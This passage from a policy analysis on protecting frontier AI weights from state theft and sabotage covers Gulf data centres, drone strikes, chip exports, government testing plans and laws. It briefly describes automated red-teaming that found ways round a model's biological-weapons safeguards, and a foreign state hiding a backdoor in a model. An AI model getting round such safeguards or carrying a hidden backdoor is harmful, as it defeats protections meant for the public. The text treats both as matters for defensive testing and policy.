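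Only two entries appear on both top-ten lists: sharing information about attacks and managing the risks of AI agents. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth, but neither made the cost-effective list, where a website of security resources ranked first. Funding the cost-effective projects first would bring quick results and leave the slow hardware work until last, which is the opposite of what the SL5 draft recommends. Government-supported background checks, tenth on the cost-effective list, are an exception because they take a long time to set up.

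The agenda's most important item was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. If it worked, it would help during the years before SL5 is ready, without requiring any company to construct a building. Isolated facilities are not among the agenda's priorities, although partnerships between companies and government, ranked sixth for importance, could pay for them.

The workshop had only 14 people, so a few different scores could have changed the order. Some of the people behind the agenda also have money at stake, including three who work for Irregular, a company that AI developers pay to attack their systems and find weaknesses. Irregular's researchers helped design the study, in which standards for that kind of testing came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this in detail, and independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced the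 results. Self-interest is less likely to explain the high rankings for hardware, since Irregular's disclosed business is testing and assessment.

### Whether AI helps the defender or the thief

AI could change how long it takes to build protection against states, because it can now find software flaws without a person guiding it. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the evidence for this clear. A company can use this ability to find and repair flaws in its own code, and a spy agency can use it to search the same software for a way in.

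A simple example shows why the defender has to be thorough. Suppose a company's systems contain 100 serious flaws and an attacker without AI would find 2 of them. With AI, the attacker finds half of whatever flaws remain. To keep the attacker at 2, the company has to find and fix 96 of the 100. If it fixes 90, the attacker still finds 5, which is more than it would have found without AI.

The company can make the task easier by reducing the amount of software it has to check. If an enclave runs so little code that it has only 10 flaws, fixing 8 of them leaves the attacker with 1 on average. This is a good reason to allow very little software near the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues do, and AI makes that approach more valuable.

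Frontier developers also have advantages that most defenders lack. They can read all their own code, while an attacker may have to guess at parts of it, and they can use their strongest models before anyone else can. Anthropic has used its models since Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests AI. In a separate test, its automated system searched for ways round its biological weapons safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months. Getting round a safeguard isn't the same as breaking into a network, but the speed suggests how much more testing a company could do.

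Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. Nevo warns that defenders are usually slower to adopt new tools because they have to test a repair, get it approved and install it on important systems without breaking anything. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it. AI companies also depend on software and equipment from many suppliers, and have to wait for some of them to make repairs. Gekker and colleagues warn that as AI writes more code, it may add flaws faster than people can review them.

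A developer's advantage lasts only until its attackers catch up. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will have models with comparable hacking ability in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already. So a developer may have only a few months to find flaws with a tool that its most capable attackers lack. It could repair a great deal of software in that time, but AI won't stop a bribed employee from helping a spy, and it can't add a missing security feature to chips already in the data centre.

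## Data centres abroad, chip exports and the role of government

Outside assessors doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic could keep out a capable state, and full protection is unlikely before 2028 or 2029. Until then, the damage from a theft also depends on where developers run their models, whose money they take and who can buy the chips a thief would need. Anyone who expects AGI soon has reason to take these choices as seriously as the controls on a company's network.

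### OpenAI's plans in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025. American and Emirati officials said OpenAI had agreed to be its first tenant and planned to take a fifth of the capacity, in a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE. G42, which leads the project, is an Emirati company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and brother of the UAE's president. In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

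The case for the deal is that computing power largely decides who leads in AI, and that friendly countries can supply money and electricity that the United States lacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, says in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE has promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, said countries supporting American values should "remain within our technology ecosystem", according to The Edge Singapore. G42 has been one of Cerebras's biggest customers, but Feldman has a point, because a country that can't buy American chips may buy Chinese ones.

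Someone who expects AGI within two years could sincerely accept this argument. If an American site would wait three years for a grid connection, an extra gigawatt abroad might decide who reaches AGI first. But the Gulf's spare energy is also limited. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

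The main objection to data centres abroad is that whoever runs a building can reach the machines inside it. Critics already doubt that Anthropic can protect its model weights from the staff of Amazon and Google. In Abu Dhabi, the landlord's controlling owner is also a senior security official of a foreign government, so it would be hard to tell theft by a dishonest technician from a state operation.

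The published terms of the deal are mostly about chips. In July 2026 BIS let certain buyers in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) covers the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they haven't become American companies by 6 April 2027. BIS keeps an officer in the UAE and works with the authorities there to stop smugglers from diverting American technology. But the rule sets no standard for guarding the model weights that companies load onto the chips.

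In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule placing the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, Woodward and Rogoyski explain. The rule would also have required companies to meet federal security standards at large data centres they built abroad under its approval scheme. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

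Whether the Abu Dhabi plan is consistent with a belief that AGI is near depends on which models run there. OpenAI could serve its public models from the UAE and keep the ones it uses for research in the United States. A state that can already steal a public model from an American server would gain little from being able to steal it from the UAE too. It would be much harder to justify using a data centre run by a foreign government's company to host an unreleased model that automates research. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati agency and business to the world's most advanced models, which suggests that strong models would run there, though not necessarily unreleased ones.

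OpenAI may not have committed itself yet. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) that the company still hadn't signed a lease, though it told reporters it was making good progress. In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI might have held back because of security, price or its wider retreat from Stargate sites abroad, but by September it also had to consider the risk of missile attacks.

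### Attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Next Web (2026) reported that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline for more than 24 hours, disrupting banks, payments and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf. Amazon confirmed the damage, including damage from the water used to fight the fires.

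Some of Iran's later claims are less certain. It said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April, which Dubai's media office denied. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Satellite images showed damage to two data centres there, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, but this does not confirm that the hub was destroyed.

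In updates in September, Amazon said it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had moved out by then, some using backups.

Cloud companies split a region into zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. This works well when zones fail independently. If each of three zones has a 3% chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing all three is 0.03³, or about 0.003%. But suppose the 3% comes from a 5% chance of war, in which each zone has a 60% chance of failing. The chance of losing all three is then 0.05 × 0.6³, or about 1.1%, which is 400 times as high. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its backup design could withstand.

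Iran has also threatened OpenAI's site, Stargate UAE. In April an Iranian general released a video of the site with a message that nothing stays hidden from Iran's sight. He threatened to attack it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

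Sabotage is a separate danger from theft because the attacker doesn't need to get the weights or stay hidden. A state with no skilled hackers and no use for a stolen model can still attack a data centre with drones. Measures that protect against theft, such as limits on outgoing data, vetted staff and isolated networks, don't stop missiles. But the attacker gains no new ability from sabotage, and a developer with a copy of the weights elsewhere loses only the chips and the time needed to replace them.

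Protecting a model against either bombing or theft can leave it more exposed to the other. A company can keep copies in many places so that bombs are less likely to destroy them all, but each place gives a thief another chance. If a spy has an independent 3% chance of getting into any one site, the chance of getting into at least one of five is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Limiting outgoing data slows theft, but it also slows evacuation. At 10 megabits a second, a company would need more than 18 days to send a two-terabyte model out of a building under attack. It could switch the limit off, but a thief might be waiting for it to do so. Keeping one or two encrypted backups at equally secure sites would avoid most of this problem.

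The UAE is now likely to spread the later phases of its campus across the country. Reuters' sources said officials have considered air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned. One security firm estimated that walls and protection for servers would add 5–7% to a site's cost, or $1.5–2.1 billion for Stargate UAE. The firm sells such protection, and its estimate doesn't include missile defence. Building underground would also take several times as long, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. If a developer expects AGI in 2028, much of that capacity might not be ready in time to be useful.

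### Taking money from Gulf states

Gulf governments also invest in the developers. Fattah and colleagues describe state-backed funds in the region as significant investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026.

In July 2025 *WIRED* published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

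Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the region because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over the AI supply chain. He wanted Anthropic to accept money only from investors who would get a financial return and no such control. This distinction makes sense if AGI is near, because the operator of a data centre may have physical access to a company's servers, whereas a shareholder without special rights has no access to them.

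The distinction is weaker when a company has to keep raising money. An investor who might provide half of the next round can ask for a data centre in return, because they would be harder to replace than one who provided a tenth of the last. In the memo, Amodei worried that the largest sums might come with such requests, and said Anthropic should see how much it could raise without agreeing to them.

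Amodei also argued that a company can want a rule against something and still reluctantly do it once everyone else does. Anthropic reasons the same way about security, and the argument has the same weakness in both cases, because every company can point to the others. But the memo is hard to read as evidence of disbelief in AGI, since Amodei told his staff in private that AI was likely to become the most powerful technology in the world, and used that to explain which deals he would refuse.

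### Selling chips to China

A stolen model is useful only to someone with chips to run it on. If China had a million suitable chips to spare and each copy of a stolen research model needed 16, it could run 62,500 copies at once. With a tenth of the chips, it could run 6,250. Restricting chips therefore limits the damage from a theft, and a developer that admits it can't stop capable states from stealing its models has more reason to support restrictions.

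Amodei has for years opposed selling advanced chips to China, and in January 2026 he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His position is consistent with his forecasts, though it also suits Anthropic's business, because Chinese developers with fewer chips are weaker competitors.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which would profit from selling more chips to China, argues that the controls have backfired. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% over about four years, while Chinese companies developed chips of their own. On this view, the United States gains more if Chinese developers depend on American hardware, and Nvidia can spend the profits on designing better chips.

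Much of this disagreement is about dates. Suppose China makes 100 units of computing power this year. Without American chips, its output grows by 70% a year. If it can import 150 units a year, local chipmakers lose customers and their output grows by only 30% a year. The table shows China's cumulative computing power in each case, using these invented numbers.

| End of year | Without imports | With imports |
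|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 250 |
| 2 | 270 | 530 |
| 3 | 559 | 849 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 1,219 |
| 5 | 1,885 | 1,654 |

Selling chips gives China more computing power for the first four years and less from the fifth. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead should therefore oppose the sales if they expect AGI in two years, but could support them if they expect it in ten. The argument for selling also requires that imports slow China's own chip industry. If that industry grew by 70% a year despite the imports, China would have 2,635 units after five years, and selling would never help the United States on this measure.

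China may not let chip imports slow the growth of its own chip industry. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" Nvidia's H200 chip. A government that turns down good foreign chips to help its own manufacturers can accept them later if it needs more computing power quickly.

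### The export rules in December 2026

American policy doesn't follow either argument consistently. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers there in return for 25% of the revenue. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the government may collect its share through a tariff because the law forbids charging for export licences.

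Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell H200s and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In November the same bureau tightened the rules on chips outside China. Until then, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent them in another country's data centre. The new rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so renting large blocks of them to Chinese companies now requires a licence. The bureau announced the rule on the 16th, and cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get licences or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026),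 a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sales to five more countries will also need licences.

This closes an important gap, since a thief could have run a stolen model on rented chips, but it does nothing about chips already in China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, 50% more than all of Stargate UAE. Nobody has published a precise count, because smuggled chips aren't declared to customs. If the estimate is roughly right, China could already run a stolen model on a very large scale.

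A government that believed AGI was two years away would probably not take a 25% share of chip sales to its main rival. But it might if it thought AGI was ten years away, or if its officials disagreed and different ones won different arguments. The mixed record makes the last explanation plausible.

### What a government can supply

Foreign intelligence agencies are already paying attention to particular American models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen didn't accuse anyone of using them against China, but an agency that sees a model as a danger to its country's infrastructure has good reason to want a copy.

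The most detailed proposal for government help is Nevo's plan for a national push to SL5 over two to three years. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a think tank in Washington, published it. Nevo wants the White House to coordinate the work, and divides it among agencies that can do things companies can't:

- The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception. In some tests they would start with an employee's login details. Companies would have to fix serious problems quickly.
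- Intelligence agencies would collect information about plots to steal or sabotage AI, warn the companies, and speed up security clearances so that more staff could read the warnings.
- The government would share methods for making hardware tamper-resistant, some of which it has so far kept secret.
- Officials would develop background checks for AI staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a precedent, but companies might need exceptions from employment law.
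- The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware and software back through their suppliers, including the shipping routes on which someone could tamper with a chip.

Nevo argues for public money partly because the harm from a compromised model may not fall on the company that built it. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model to use in a war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime, so it would have little financial reason to search for the backdoor, even though the military and the power grid might depend on the model.

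The plan would end with a secure data centre that the government owns and runs in partnership with companies, as it does its national laboratories. Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without forcing anyone to use it yet. He argues that developing the tools wouldn't slow AI research, though using them might. If the push began in January 2027, it would finish between January 2029 and January 2030, about when the draft SL5 standard's own option is meant to be ready.

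If the NSA tests Anthropic's security by breaking in through a secret flaw, the company will want to fix the flaw, and the NSA may lose a way of spying on someone else. The NSA therefore has a reason to hold back its best methods, even though they would make the test most useful. The tests would also teach the government how to break into the companies.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton oversees the agencies that would have to supply the warnings and much of the testing in Nevo's plan, so the task force could organise that help without waiting for Congress.

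### Legal duties to protect weights

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security. A company that promised only to keep out amateurs, and did so, could comply with this part of the law. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

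The European Union requires more. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the July 2025 Code of Practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

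"Any others it expects" could be a strict requirement, because a company that says publicly that foreign agencies want its models can hardly claim not to expect them. But the code lets the company set its own goal, and the word "adequate" allows regulators to accept that nobody can yet stop the best attackers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would matter much more to a large developer than California's penalty.

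The United States has no general federal law on protecting model weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, an executive order in June 2026 created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. This review could miss the most dangerous period, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a thief can steal it during that time.

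In June 2026 *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed regulations for frontier developers. Companies would have to maintain a security programme that is "robust to external and insider threats" and give a government agency the details on request. They would test their defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of problem they found and whether they had fixed them. They would also report attempts at distillation to the agency and to one another.

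The proposal improves on California's law in how it treats theft.

| | Security for weights | When the company must report a theft |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish its practices and follow them | Within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| EU Code of Practice | Choose which attackers to stop, within limits, and meet that goal | Within 5 days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
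| Anthropic's proposal | Maintain a programme scaled to the consequences of a breach | Within 15 days, whether or not anyone is hurt |

Under California's SB 53, a foreign government could copy a model and use it quietly for research, and the company might never have to tell California. The law sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and other kinds of incident can also trigger a report. Anthropic's proposal would require companies to report such copying.

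In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends security at about SL4 for AI that automates research, but its proposed law doesn't mention SL4 or any other security level. The proposal includes ways for an agency to block a dangerous model, for instance when an independent evaluator finds that the model as deployed poses a significant risk of catastrophe, but weak security isn't a separate ground for blocking one. An evaluator might count the danger of theft as part of the overall risk, but Anthropic doesn't say that evaluators must.

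A requirement to be "robust to … insider threats" might also exceed what Anthropic now provides, since its own standard excludes sophisticated insiders. If Anthropic means to include them, it is asking the government to require something it hasn't achieved, which would fit its claim that it wants rules for everyone that it can't follow alone. If it means only ordinary insiders, the proposal would write its present standard into law. A regulator would have to decide which meaning applies before it could inspect anyone.

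### Who pays, who inspects and who controls the model

Voluntary standards, licensing and a state-run project would each divide cost and power differently. Nevo's secure sites fall between licensing and a state project, because the government would own the buildings but companies would help run them.

| | Who pays for security | Who inspects | Who controls the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | The company | The company and testers it hires | The company |
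| Licensing | The company, with public money for inspectors | A regulator | The company, unless the regulator stops it |
| Government-owned secure sites | Mostly taxpayers | Government agencies | Shared by contract |
| State-run project | Taxpayers | The government itself, with some oversight from legislators | The government |

Voluntary standards can start at once, but they leave the company to pay for protecting everyone else. In the earlier example, a company certain of AGI would gain $15 billion from security that cost $20 billion, while the world would gain $300 billion. A subsidy of just over $5 billion would change the company's decision. If the company put the chance of AGI at 50%, the subsidy would have to exceed $12.5 billion, which is still a good bargain for the public. The government would have to check that the company spent the money on security it wouldn't have bought anyway.

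Licensing needs no subsidy, and it deals with competition directly because every developer has to bear the cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a government could introduce it in stages. Companies would first tell the government about large training runs and how they protect the weights. Later they would need approval before training and would have to meet stricter security standards, with help from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5. To detect secret training runs, inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in data centres, since a chip busy with such a run would answer too late. A company that refused to take part wouldn't be allowed to collect enough chips to train a frontier model.

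That would give the regulator great power, which a government can use clumsily. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew both worldwide because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans at short notice. The order covered foreigners working in the United States, and the department didn't exempt Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction until 26 June. Customers abroad got Fable back on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the department had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies.

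The order also did nothing to protect the weights from theft. It restricted who could use the running models, and companies can already cut off that kind of access. A licensing system designed for security would instead base approval on who can reach the weights, how quickly data can leave the building and whether government testers have managed to get in. The government would publish those conditions in advance, so that a company could meet them before its model was ready.

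A state-run project could pay for the strongest protection and would have the easiest access to secret intelligence. But it would lose its main outside inspector, because the government would be checking its own work, and whoever controlled the government would control the model. Belfield prefers a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, which would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. Allies would share the cost and could object if one government tried to misuse the result. But each partner would bring its own staff and suppliers, and a spy would need to recruit only one person from any of them.

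These options also take different amounts of time. A company can adopt a voluntary standard this month, a regulator usually needs a law and then months to write detailed rules, and an allied project would have to begin with a treaty or something close to one. A government that expected AGI by 2028 would therefore have to start by helping and subsidising existing companies, even if it thought licensing or a joint project would be better in the long run. It could attach conditions to that help from the beginning, such as requiring companies to report any theft promptly and let government hackers test their security regularly.
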